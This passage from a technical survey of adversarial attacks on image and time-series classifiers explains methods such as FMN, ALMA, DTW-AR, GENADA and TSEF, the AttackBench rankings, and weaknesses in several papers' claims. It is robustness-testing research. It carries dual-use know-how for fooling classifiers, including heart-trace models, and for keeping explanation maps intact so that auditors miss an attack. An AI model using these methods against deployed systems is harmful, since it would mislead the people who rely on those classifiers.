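DDN works only for $L_2$. Its third part always puts $\delta$ exactly at distance $\varepsilon$, which works poorly for sparse distances because it stops the attack from exploring nearby changes. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, an attack that projects $\delta$ only when its distance is larger than $\varepsilon$. FMN handles $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. For $L_0$, the projection keeps the $\varepsilon$ largest entries of $\delta$ and sets the rest to zero.

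FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the margin, and it uses the margin's value to estimate how far away the boundary is. Until the attack first succeeds, it sets

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{L(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla L(x+\delta)\|_q}$$

This is the distance at which the margin would reach zero if the model were linear. The norm $q$ is the dual of $p$, which is 2 for $L_2$, 1 for $L_\infty$, and $\infty$ for $L_1$. In the one-dimensional example, the first estimate is $0 + 3/2 = 1.5$, which is exact. DDN needed nine steps to get past the boundary in the same example. For the toy detector with a score of 0.6 and a gradient of (3, 4), the estimates are 0.6/5 = 0.12 in $L_2$, 0.6/7 = 0.086 in $L_\infty$, and 0.6/4 = 0.15 in $L_1$, and all three are exact.

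Real networks bend, so the estimate needs correcting. After the first success, FMN multiplies the limit by $1-\gamma_k$ when the current input fools the model and by $1+\gamma_k$ when it doesn't. On each reduction it also caps the limit at the best distance found so far. The factor shrinks over the $K$ steps of the run:

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right)$$

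The input therefore crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller swings. The gradient steps also move it along the boundary until no nearby boundary point is closer to the original, though this may be only a local minimum of the distance. An attacker can also start from an input of another class. FMN then begins with a binary search along the line between that input and the original to find a point near the boundary.

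*HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning the attack's settings, instead describes the attack as starting with an infinite distance limit, so that it can explore freely in its first steps.

### ALMA and PDPGD: a weight that corrects itself

Attacks such as DDN and FMN rely on the geometry of the $L_p$ distances. Many other distances, such as measures of perceived colour difference, have no convenient projection, so they have to stay in the loss. The attacker can still avoid searching for the distance's weight.

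In the one-dimensional example the smallest weight that worked was 1.5. At the boundary, the squared distance rises by 3 per unit of change and the margin falls by 2, and 1.5 is the ratio of the two. Optimisation theory calls this number the Lagrange multiplier, and it has standard methods for estimating one. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted such a method and called the result ALMA. The attacker minimises

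$$D(x+\delta,\ x) + P(d,\ \rho,\ \mu)$$

where $D$ is any differentiable distance and $d$ is the classification term, which is below zero when the model is wrong. $P$ is a penalty on $d$ whose slope at $d = 0$ is the multiplier $\mu$. A larger $\rho$ makes the penalty steeper for correct answers and flatter for wrong ones. So $P$ replaces $c \cdot L$, and $\mu$ plays the role of $c$.

The classical method minimises this sum, sets $\mu$ to the slope of $P$ at the solution, and repeats. A textbook choice of $P$ has slope $\max(0,\ \mu + \rho d)$. In the one-dimensional example, with $\rho = 1$ and $\mu$ starting at 1, successive rounds give changes of 1.333, 1.444, 1.481 and 1.494. $\mu$ takes the same values. Both approach 1.5, and each round removes two-thirds of the remaining error.

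A full minimisation in every round is too slow for a network, so ALMA updates $\delta$ and $\mu$ together at every step. Taking the new slope directly makes $\mu$ jump about, so the attack averages it with the old value:

$$\mu \leftarrow \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,P'(d,\ \rho,\ \mu)$$

For one digit, the final change had a length of 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with $\alpha = 0.9$. At regular intervals, ALMA also multiplies $\rho$ by a fixed factor if it hasn't yet fooled the model and $d$ has fallen by less than, say, 5%.

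ALMA uses the difference-of-logits ratio for $d$, so that large logits don't change the balance between $d$ and the distance. The ratio doesn't work in two-class problems, so the tester would have to use the plain margin instead.

PDPGD, which Matyasko and Chau proposed in 2021, stands for primal-dual proximal gradient descent. A primal-dual method also adjusts the weight during the run, but it skips the curved penalty. In textbook form, for a weight $\lambda$ and step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the updates are

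$$\delta \leftarrow \text{prox}\left(\delta - \alpha\lambda\nabla L\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \beta L)$$

With the margin as $L$, the weight grows while the model is right and falls once it is wrong. The proximal step, "prox", reduces the distance term exactly instead of following its gradient, which helps with distances that have corners. For $L_1$, it is the shrinking step that EAD uses. With $|\delta|$ as the distance in the one-dimensional example, the two updates balance at $\delta = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and this $\lambda$ equals the threshold for $c$ in the earlier table.

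### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed features

$L_0$ defeats all gradient-based penalties, since a pixel that changes by 0.001 counts as much as one that changes by 0.3, and a slightly larger or smaller change leaves the count as it was. σ-zero (2025), whose developers include several of those behind AttackBench, replaces the count with a smooth approximation. A standard one is

$$\|\delta\|_0 \approx \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

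With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The slope is about 16.5 at 0.01 and 0.07 at 0.3, so the penalty pushes small changes hard towards zero and barely affects large ones. A squared penalty instead pushes hardest on large changes and barely affects small ones.

The smooth count replaces the distance penalty in the weighted sum, and the classification term can stay the same. Gradient steps rarely reduce a change to exactly zero, so the attack also needs a cut-off that removes the tiny changes that remain.

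### One budget or a whole curve

Since one run of a minimum-distance attack gives the robust accuracy at every budget, a tester can plot it against $\varepsilon$ as a robustness curve. A fixed-budget attack supplies a single point on that curve. Here are two points from each of three curves that Rony and colleagues measured for digit classifiers, with $L_2$ budgets:

| Network | Accuracy at 1.5 | Accuracy at 2.0 |
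|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| Trained on DDN examples | 87.2% | 74.8% |

A single budget of 1.5 would have hidden how steeply the second network declines. (Mądry and colleagues trained it against $L_\infty$ attacks, so the comparison flatters the third.)

Every point on a measured curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it 26 points too high. The figures above use the smallest change that any of three attacks found. For the Mądry network at 1.5, using only one attack would have given 73.0% with Carlini–Wagner, 69.9% with DDN and 93.1% with DeepFool.

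If a specification fixes the budget, a fixed-budget attack uses all its computation to test that budget. When there is no agreed budget, as with most data other than images, a curve of results across budgets is more useful because readers can apply their own limit.

### Why confident errors transfer better

A minimum-distance attack stops at the boundary of the model it was run on, and another model's boundary will be somewhere else. Suppose a surrogate and its target are both linear, each with a boundary 1.5 from the input, and their gradients are 37 degrees apart. The smallest change that makes the surrogate misclassify the input has length 1.5, but it moves the input only $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$ towards the target's boundary, so the target still classifies it correctly. A fixed-budget attack on the surrogate with $\varepsilon = 2$ moves the input 1.6 towards the target's boundary, which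 is enough to cross it.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) take it as established by earlier work that high-confidence adversarial examples transfer better, so they use maximum-confidence attacks throughout. Carlini and Wagner also found that transfer rose as they increased $\kappa$, the confidence they required. A distance budget raises confidence by allowing larger perturbations, whereas $\kappa$ sets it directly in logits.

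Demontis and colleagues show that, besides confidence, transfer depends on the size of the target's input gradients, how well they align with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. Simpler surrogates typically work better because their loss is smoother, so an attack is less likely to end in a local optimum that exists only in the surrogate. An example that a poor surrogate misclassifies with high confidence may therefore still fail against the target. A tester with full access to the target does not need transfer, so minimum-distance examples are adequate.

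### AttackBench: which attacks find the smallest changes

Each paper that introduced a new attack reported that it beat earlier ones, but the papers usually tested on different networks and with different amounts of computation. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and some of them on four ImageNet networks. Every implementation had the limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes described in the previous section.

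They score an attack by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve available, which takes the smallest change that any attack found for each input:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the accuracy on clean inputs and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve, up to $\varepsilon_0$. (The printed formula has the robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$ in place of $\rho_0$, but that accuracy is zero by definition.) An attack that finds no adversarial examples within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%.

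The area under a curve is the average distance, with failures counted as $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the best distances for five inputs are again 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30, and an attack finds 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. The areas are 0.096 and 0.116, and $\rho_0\varepsilon_0 = 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, so the attack scores 0.124/0.144 = 86%. If the last input had needed a change of 3.0 and the attack had found it, the score would be 99%, although the attack did no better on the other four. One very robust input can therefore push every attack's score on a network towards 100%, so small differences between scores near 100% deserve some caution.

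The leaders, with CIFAR-10 scores averaged over the five networks, were:

| Distance | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| $L_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| $L_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| $L_\infty$ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD |

APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so its scores come from the search over budgets. The most surprising result here is that APGD keeps up with attacks designed to minimise distance. On ImageNet with $L_1$, it beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took three times as long.

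Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its raw size doesn't set the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Their losses differ. DDN uses cross-entropy and FMN uses the margin, yet their $L_2$ scores on CIFAR-10 are only about two points apart.

AttackBench shares authors with several of the winning attacks, including σ-zero, FMN and DDN, and with AdvLib, one of the libraries that did best. This overlap is no reason to dismiss the ranking, since the code is public and two of the leaders, PDPGD and APGD, come from other groups. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues still name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistent leaders, and they maintain an online leaderboard for newer attacks.

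The averages hide large differences between networks. ALMA did not have the second-highest average score for any distance, but it came first for $L_2$ on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 98.4%. On a second network, whose defence obscures the gradient, it scored 37.6%. FAB, an attack that repeatedly projects onto a linear estimate of the boundary, scored 95.6% on the first network and 1.2% on the second. AdvLib's version of APGD scored about 96% on both. No attack averaged 100%, so a careful test uses more than one.

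The drop from 90.9% to 26% mentioned in the first section is for APGD with $L_1$ on CIFAR-10. The original code scored 90.9%, and the ART library's version scored 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets, so the attack reported changes that were much too large. A tester with no limit on passes, or with only one perturbation budget to check, might never notice the difference.

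There was another large gap on ImageNet, where AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% with $L_2$ and the original code scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. The loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because on the five CIFAR-10 networks AdvLib's version averages 90.8% and the original 92.9%.

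## Time-series classifiers: distances that fit the data

The $L_p$ distances compare each number in the attacked input with the number at the same position in the original. This suits images better than time series, such as heart traces or motion-sensor readings, where the same event can come a little earlier or later. For example, moving the spike in (0, 0, 1, 0) one step earlier gives (0, 1, 0, 0), at a squared Euclidean distance of 2. Deleting the spike gives (0, 0, 0, 0), at a squared distance of only 1, so a Euclidean penalty is smaller for erasing an event than for moving it.

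Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches up the two series before comparing them. One value may match several neighbouring values in the other series, as long as the matching starts at the first pair, ends at the last pair and never goes back in time. DTW is the smallest total difference that any such matching gives, which is 0 for the moved spike and 1 for the deleted one. A program finds it by filling in a table, where $d$ is the difference between two values:

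$$C_{i,j} = d(x_i, x'_j) + \min\left(C_{i-1,j},\ C_{i,j-1},\ C_{i-1,j-1}\right)$$

Here is the table for the moved spike, with the original series down the side and the changed one along the top. The DTW distance is in the last cell.

| | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros from the top left to the bottom right trace the best matching, called the alignment path. A path straight down the diagonal corresponds to the ordinary position-by-position comparison.

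DTW can also be too permissive. A spike can move from one end of a flat recording to the other, or widen to several times its length, and the DTW distance will still be zero. When the class depends on timing, as in detecting early heartbeats, DTW does not count the timing changes that separate the classes.

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that Euclidean attacks on time series can produce inputs that truly belong to another class. On WISDM, a set of activity recordings from phones, they found series of different classes at an $L_2$ distance of 2 or less, while FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. A Euclidean budget large enough for the attack therefore also includes genuine series from other classes. They don't say which distance the budget limits, and if it limits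 each value separately, as is usual for these attacks, the attacks' $L_2$ distances were much larger than 2. The overlap between classes is a good reason to distrust the budget, but it doesn't show that the attacked series resemble another class, because an attack moves a series in a different direction from the one that leads to a genuine neighbour.

### DTW-AR

Belkhouja and colleagues' attack, DTW-AR, is targeted and uses Carlini and Wagner's classification term with $\kappa = 5$, so the term reaches its minimum, $\rho = -5$, once the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by 5. They want this margin because they also test the attacked series on networks that the attack did not use.

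The obvious distance penalty is DTW itself. Its minimum has a kink wherever two paths tie, so they first consider soft-DTW, which replaces the minimum in the table with a smooth version:

$$\text{min}_\gamma(a,b,c) = -\gamma\log\left(e^{-a/\gamma}+e^{-b/\gamma}+e^{-c/\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the soft minimum of three values of 1 is 0.89 instead of 1. These errors add up over the dynamic-programming table, and soft-DTW can be negative even for two identical series, so a tester shouldn't report it as the size of a change.

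Soft-DTW is also slow, because the attack has to fill in the whole table at every gradient step. For a series of 405 time steps, the table has 164,025 cells, while a single alignment path visits at most 809 of them.

DTW-AR therefore picks one alignment path $P$ at random before the attack starts and keeps it throughout. It adds up the differences along that path only:

$$\text{dist}_P(x, x') = \sum_{(i,j)\in P} d(x_i, x'_j)$$

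DTW is the smallest such sum over all paths, so if $\text{dist}_P$, the sum along one path $P$, is within the budget, DTW is too. A different random path leads to a different attacked series.

The random path also forces the attack to use a warped alignment, a benefit that Belkhouja and colleagues don't mention. Under true DTW, the best match for a barely changed series is usually the position-by-position one, so the attack starts out as a Euclidean attack and may stay one.

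The paper also claims as a theorem that minimising $\text{dist}_P$ is equivalent to minimising DTW, and that the two distances are equal at the end. A series of two values is a counterexample. Let $x = (0, 1)$, use squared differences, and let $P$ match the first attacked value with both original values and the second with the last. The sum along $P$ is smallest for $x' = (0.5, 1)$, where it is 0.5. The diagonal path gives 0.25, so DTW is at most half of $\text{dist}_P$. The proof fails because it minimises each difference separately, although one attacked value may appear in several of them. In the paper's test on ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, the best path did move towards the random one during the attack, so $\text{dist}_P$ may often be a fairly tight upper bound on DTW in practice.

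### A reward for Euclidean distance

The full distance part of the loss has a second term, which rewards the attacker for moving away from the original in the ordinary sense:

$$\alpha_1\,\text{dist}_P(x,x') - \alpha_2\,\text{dist}_{\text{diag}}(x,x')$$

The purpose is to find series close under DTW that a Euclidean attack would miss. Belkhouja and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in their attacks, a risky choice, as the one-spike series shows. The table uses absolute differences and the path from the first example.

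| Attacked series | DTW | Along $P$ | Along the diagonal | Loss, $\alpha_2 = 0.5$ | Loss, $\alpha_2 = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0), unchanged | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 7 | −1 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the loss doesn't distinguish the moved spike from a series whose last value has jumped to 5. The path matches that value only with the same position in the other series, so the two terms cancel and changing the value doesn't affect the loss. With $\alpha_2$ at half of $\alpha_1$, the loss ranks the three changed series correctly. For adversarial training, $\alpha_1$ is drawn from 0.1 to 1 and $\alpha_2$ from 0 to 1. Whenever $\alpha_2$ is larger, moving such a value further away lowers the loss without limit.

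Nothing else in the published algorithm limits the distance. It has no step that enforces the budget, and it keeps the attempt with the lowest distance loss, which may not have a small DTW distance. A tester who uses this loss should keep $\alpha_2$ below $\alpha_1$ and compute the true DTW distance of the final series, which requires filling in the table only once.

### How well DTW-AR worked

On five sets of multichannel recordings, DTW-AR reached its target for every series when it had full access to the network. It also transferred well, with success rates of 65% to 98% against ordinary LSTMs (recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time) and 73% to 95% against transformers. On AtrialFibrillation the rates were 97% and 95%, but those networks classified only 26% and 22% of clean series correctly, so these results are weak evidence of transfer.

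Belkhouja and colleagues also used the attack for training. They compared it with training on random warps, which drop some time steps and stretch the rest to fill the gap. These are the accuracies on clean series and on DTW-AR examples:

| Dataset | Random-warp training, clean | Random-warp training, attacked | DTW-AR training, clean | DTW-AR training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 42% | 29% | 42% | 82% |
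| Epilepsy | 90% | 26% | 98% | 96% |
| ERing | 90% | 43% | 96% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 20% | 75% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 52% | 86% | 92% |

Random warps were clearly no substitute for DTW-AR examples in training. But after DTW-AR training, four of the five networks did better on attacked series than on clean ones, which was also the symptom of label leaking. An attacker could have lowered accuracy on Heartbeat from 96% to 75% by leaving the series unchanged, so the right-hand column does not show robust accuracy. In a related test, Belkhouja and colleagues used examples that had fooled the original network. If they did so here, the trained networks never faced an attack aimed at them. The gains on clean series are more believable, and they are large enough to be useful on Epilepsy and Heartbeat.

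The comparison with soft-DTW is also less decisive than it looks. Belkhouja and colleagues report that DTW-AR still fooled networks trained on soft-DTW examples and that soft-DTW finds only one example per series, but random starting points would let it find more. They acknowledge that DTW-AR is slower than the plain Carlini–Wagner attack, but found it more effective.

### Does a larger set of candidates make a better attack?

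Belkhouja and colleagues prove that every series within a given squared Euclidean distance of the original is also within the same DTW distance of it, and that some series within that DTW distance are outside the squared Euclidean distance. The moved spike is an example for any distance limit below 2. They conclude that DTW has "an appropriate bias for the time-series domain".

The proof doesn't support that conclusion. Dividing the Euclidean distance by two also admits every old candidate and many new ones, but this only loosens the budget. A distance that was always zero would admit every candidate. The extra candidates are useful only if they keep their true class, which a theorem about set sizes can't show.

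Their experiments are more relevant to the question. When they plotted a dataset called SC, the classes separated more cleanly under DTW than under Euclidean distance. But when they classified each series in Epilepsy by its nearest training series under DTW, that neighbor had the correct label only 56% of the time, while a convolutional network was right 95% of the time. A badly chosen limit on warping may partly explain this low accuracy. They also had to exclude extreme alignment paths because these produced attacked series that no longer looked like the originals, even though the DTW distance between them was small.

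DTW-AR fooled networks trained on FGSM and PGD examples, so it finds errors that this training doesn't fix. But the training examples had budgets below 1, and on WISDM, FGSM and PGD needed budgets of at least 2 to succeed reliably. Training against stronger attacks might have fixed some of these errors. A better test would be to have people label the attacked series, or a specialist if the data is medical.

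### Do the two terms need weights?

The loss adds the classification term to the distance part without using or searching for a penalty weight $c$. Belkhouja and colleagues justify this with a plot of the first 100 steps on the AtrialFibrillation dataset, where the classification term reached its floor while the distance was still falling. They report the same pattern on other datasets.

They are partly right. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the cut-off loss had the same minimum for every $c$ above a threshold. The plot and the 100% success rate both suggest that a weight of 1 was above the threshold for their networks and data.

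But the threshold depends on units. If the margin falls by 2 logits per unit of change and the penalty rises by 0.5, the attack lowers the margin to its floor. If the network's logits were ten times smaller, the margin would fall by only 0.2, and the loss would be lowest with no change. Switching a heart recording from millivolts to microvolts multiplies the penalty for the same change by a thousand. Belkhouja and colleagues suggest separate learning rates for the two terms where scaling matters, but in plain gradient descent that is the same as weighting them. A tester can omit the search for $c$ after checking that the classification term reaches its floor on every series.

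### Limits on statistics and on class membership

TSA-STAT, another 2022 attack from the same group, limits the change in summary statistics such as the mean and variance. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

$$L(x') + \sum_s \left|s(x') - s(x)\right|$$

where $s$ runs over the chosen statistics. Moving the spike costs nothing, since (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.19. But the same is true of any reordering, so an attacker could shuffle a smooth wave into noise without changing either number. TSA-STAT restricts the form of the change as well. It transforms the series with a polynomial whose coefficients the attacker optimises, which rules out most reorderings.

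Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, look at the attacked series in relation to whole classes instead of a single original. For a series that belongs to class $i$ but that the model puts in class $j$, they define a camouflage coefficient:

$$\frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average of all series in class $i$, and $d_i$ is the class's spread, measured as the average distance of its series from $m_i$. A value below 1 means that the attacked series is still closer to its own class, relative to the spread of each class. If its own class has average 0 and spread 2, and the other class has average 10 and spread 1, an attacked value of 4 scores 2/6 = 0.33. An attacked value of 7 scores 3.5/3 = 1.17, and Wang and colleagues would count the attack as a partial failure because the model's answer is now reasonable.

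TSFool is designed to keep both the change and the coefficient small, but it doesn't combine them in a weighted sum. It looks for a series that lies well inside its own class but that the classifier already gets wrong. To find one, it builds a simpler model from the classifier's outputs and looks for cases where the simpler model is right and the classifier is wrong. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series from the same class, moves it towards the misclassified one until just before the prediction changes, and adds a little random noise to change the prediction.

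Wang and colleagues report that TSFool beat nine other attacks in effectiveness, speed and imperceptibility on 11 datasets. Its weakness as a robustness test is that it attacks only series near existing errors and doesn't test the rest, so its success rate can't be converted into robust accuracy. The coefficient also has the same problem as Euclidean distance. The average of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which has no clear spike and may look like neither.

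### Networks that generate the attack

All these attacks start from scratch on each series. An attacker with many series to change can instead use the attack loss to train a second network, a generator, that takes a series and outputs an attacked version.

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, train a generator $g$ to minimise

$$\beta\,\|g(x) - x\|^2 + \left\|p(g(x)) - r(p(x))\right\|^2$$

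The first term is a distance penalty. The second compares the model's output on the attacked series with $r(p(x))$, an edited copy of its output on the clean series. The edit sets the target class to 1.5 times the largest probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the clean output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the third class is the target, the edited output is (0.33, 0.17, 0.50). This term therefore trains the generator to make the target class the most probable by a narrow margin while keeping the other classes in their original order.

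They attacked a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier based on DTW. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient, so they attacked a small surrogate network instead, which they call a student. They also used a student for the convolutional network when they assumed no access to its internals.

Direct attacks on the convolutional network produced errors on all 42 datasets, but the size of the changes varied widely. On StarLightCurves, the generator fooled the network on 899 series with a mean squared change of 0.002. On Wafer, it fooled the network on 2,805 series, but the mean squared change was 0.42. Because these datasets are scaled to a variance of 1, the typical change on Wafer was about 0.65 standard deviations, which is large enough to notice. The attack through a student fooled the convolutional network on 543 Wafer series and the DTW classifier on 1,843, so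 a classifier that ignores warps is also vulnerable. Success also depended on the target class, since on Trace the direct attack got only one series classified as class 1 but 37 as class 2.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, drop the distance penalty. Their generator $G$ produces one number per time step, and the perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\tanh(G(x))$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no value can move by more than $\varepsilon$, and no penalty weight is necessary. After training, the attack replaces tanh with the sign function, so every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. This strengthens the attack, but an output near zero, which barely changed the series in training, now changes it by the full $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on a series of 144 values, every perturbation has an $L_2$ length of 3.6.

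They consider only two-class problems and train the generator to minimise the cross-entropy of the wrong class (the inverted label). This is a good choice because, on a series the model classifies correctly with high confidence, the cross-entropy of the wrong class has its full gradient, while that of the true class has almost no gradient. In PGD, the sign step mostly hides this difference. But a generator learns from the average over many series, so if it maximised the cross-entropy of the true class instead, its updates would come mostly from series that already fool the model.

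The table shows the share of predictions changed by ten steps of iterative FGSM, by the one-pass generator, and by a version that applies its generator several times. The generator figures are the best results from several designs.

| Dataset | Network attacked | Iterative FGSM | GENADA, one pass | GENADA, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| | PatchTST | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
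| | ResCNN | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| | PatchTST | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| | ResCNN | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| | PatchTST | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| | ResCNN | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

On average, iterative FGSM changed 80% of predictions, the one-pass generator 71% and the iterated one 74%. The iterated generator's large win on PowerCons is probably partly due to a faulty baseline, since a single FGSM step changed 36.1% of the LSTM's predictions and ten steps changed only 11.3%. Iterative FGSM worked well against the LSTM on the other two datasets, which is evidence against Wang and colleagues' claim in the TSFool paper that recurrent networks are hard to attack with gradients.

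Speed is the reason to train a generator. Baronov and colleagues plot attack times that favour GENADA but give no figures in the text. The number of passes gives a rough idea. Iterative FGSM needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the attacked network for each series, and the trained generator needs one forward pass through itself. But training for the full 200 epochs on the 180 PowerCons training series takes 36,000 forward and backward passes, which would pay for iterative FGSM on 3,600 series. The test set has 180. A generator makes sense for an attacker who has to alter a stream of data as it arrives, while a tester with a fixed test set is usually better off with the gradient attack. (Karim and colleagues also describe their attack as a single forward pass, but their generator takes a gradient as one of its inputs, so each attack needs a backward pass through the student too.)

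Baronov and colleagues also train generators to imitate perturbations precomputed with iterative FGSM. The loss is the squared difference between the generated and precomputed perturbations, plus an optional penalty on size, and training does not use the attacked network. On Strawberry, their largest dataset, the best of these generators changed nearly as many predictions as iterative FGSM.

### Fooling the explanation as well

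Some systems come with an explainer, a program that marks the time steps responsible for a prediction so that a doctor or engineer can check them. An attack that changes the prediction often scatters these marks, which might give it away. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, therefore add the explanation to the loss:

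$$D\left(H(x'),\ A\right) + \lambda\,L\left(x',\ t\right)$$

$H(x')$ is the explainer's map of important time steps, $A$ is the map the attacker wants it to show, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. $L$ is the usual classification term for target $t$. In the main tests, $A$ marks the evidence for the original class, so the system predicts the wrong class but still shows the explanation for the original one.

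They argue that ordinary sign steps make this loss harder to minimize. Such a step changes every value, and each value outside the marked region can gain a little importance. If 180 values outside the region gain 0.01 each, the total is 1.8, whatever happens inside it. They prove, under some technical conditions, that the importance outside the region after one step grows with the number of values there. But the theorem covers a step on the classification term alone, so it doesn't show that the combined loss must fail.

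The TSEF attack restricts where and how the series can change. It first learns a mask that selects a few connected stretches, with one penalty for selecting too much and another for jumps in the mask. It then strengthens or weakens the frequencies of the selected part by factors between 0 and 2, and scales the result to fit an $L_\infty$ budget of 10% of the series' range.

The table compares TSEF with PGD and with ADV², an attack from image research that also uses a combined loss but has no such restrictions. The first number is how often the attack reached its target. The second is how well the explanation from TIMEX++ matches $A$, where 1 is a perfect match.

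| Dataset | PGD | ADV² | TSEF | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 84.6%, 0.258 | 79.5%, 0.617 | 84.8%, 0.845 | 1.4%, 0.786 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 74.5%, 0.484 | 73.5%, 0.630 | 78.9%, 0.661 | 9.0%, 0.452 |
| ECG (heart traces) | 94.6%, 0.639 | 93.5%, 0.705 | 95.1%, 0.713 | 9.3%, 0.636 |

On LowVar, PGD badly damaged the explanation, the combined loss repaired much of the damage, and the restrictions repaired the rest. The restrictions barely helped on the heart traces, which are the more practical case. There, PGD left the explanation about as intact as random noise did, so an auditor looking for odd explanations would probably have missed plain PGD too. In both cases, a stable explanation is poor evidence that the prediction is sound.

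### Changing the timing of handwriting

A tablet records handwriting as a series of pen positions, and adding noise to them makes the strokes visibly jittery. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, insert and delete points instead. Suppose a straight stroke has points at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Inserting one at 0.5 and deleting the one at 2 gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 3. The drawn line is the same, but the recognition network receives different numbers. On a curve, deleting a point flattens the line slightly.

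The attack, AITE, has no distance penalty. In each round, it uses the gradient of the true class's logit to estimate how much each time step supports that class. It deletes the most supportive point and inserts a midpoint where support is lowest, so the length stays the same. It repeats this until the network misclassifies the series or the attack reaches a maximum number of rounds. Some characters needed only one round.

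Tamura and colleagues crafted the attacks against a convolutional network, then tested the same characters, once each, on networks they had not used in crafting them. The table gives the accuracy after the attacks.

| Characters | Attack | Network attacked | Unseen LSTM | Unseen transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| | PGD | 12.4% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
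| | AITE | 25.5% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Chinese characters | None | 95.0% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| | PGD | 53.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| | AITE | 29.2% | 53.6% | 47.9% |

AITE was weaker than Carlini–Wagner on the network used to craft the examples and much stronger on the others. Part of the gap on the other networks arises because Tamura and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with $\kappa = 0$, which makes it stop at the first network's decision boundary and so transfer badly. A larger $\kappa$ would have made the comparison fairer. But PGD, which doesn't stop at the boundary, also transferred poorly.

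They measured visible change by drawing the characters and comparing the images on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. AITE scored 0.746 on digits, while PGD and other attacks that take sign steps scored below 0.6. Choosing the points by the size of the loss gradient raised the similarity to 0.849 but left the attacked network with 64.6% accuracy instead of 25.5%, so even without a distance penalty, the attacker has to choose between less visible changes and a more successful attack. They haven't yet asked people whether the edited characters look natural.

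## Heartbeats and speech: penalties for what people notice

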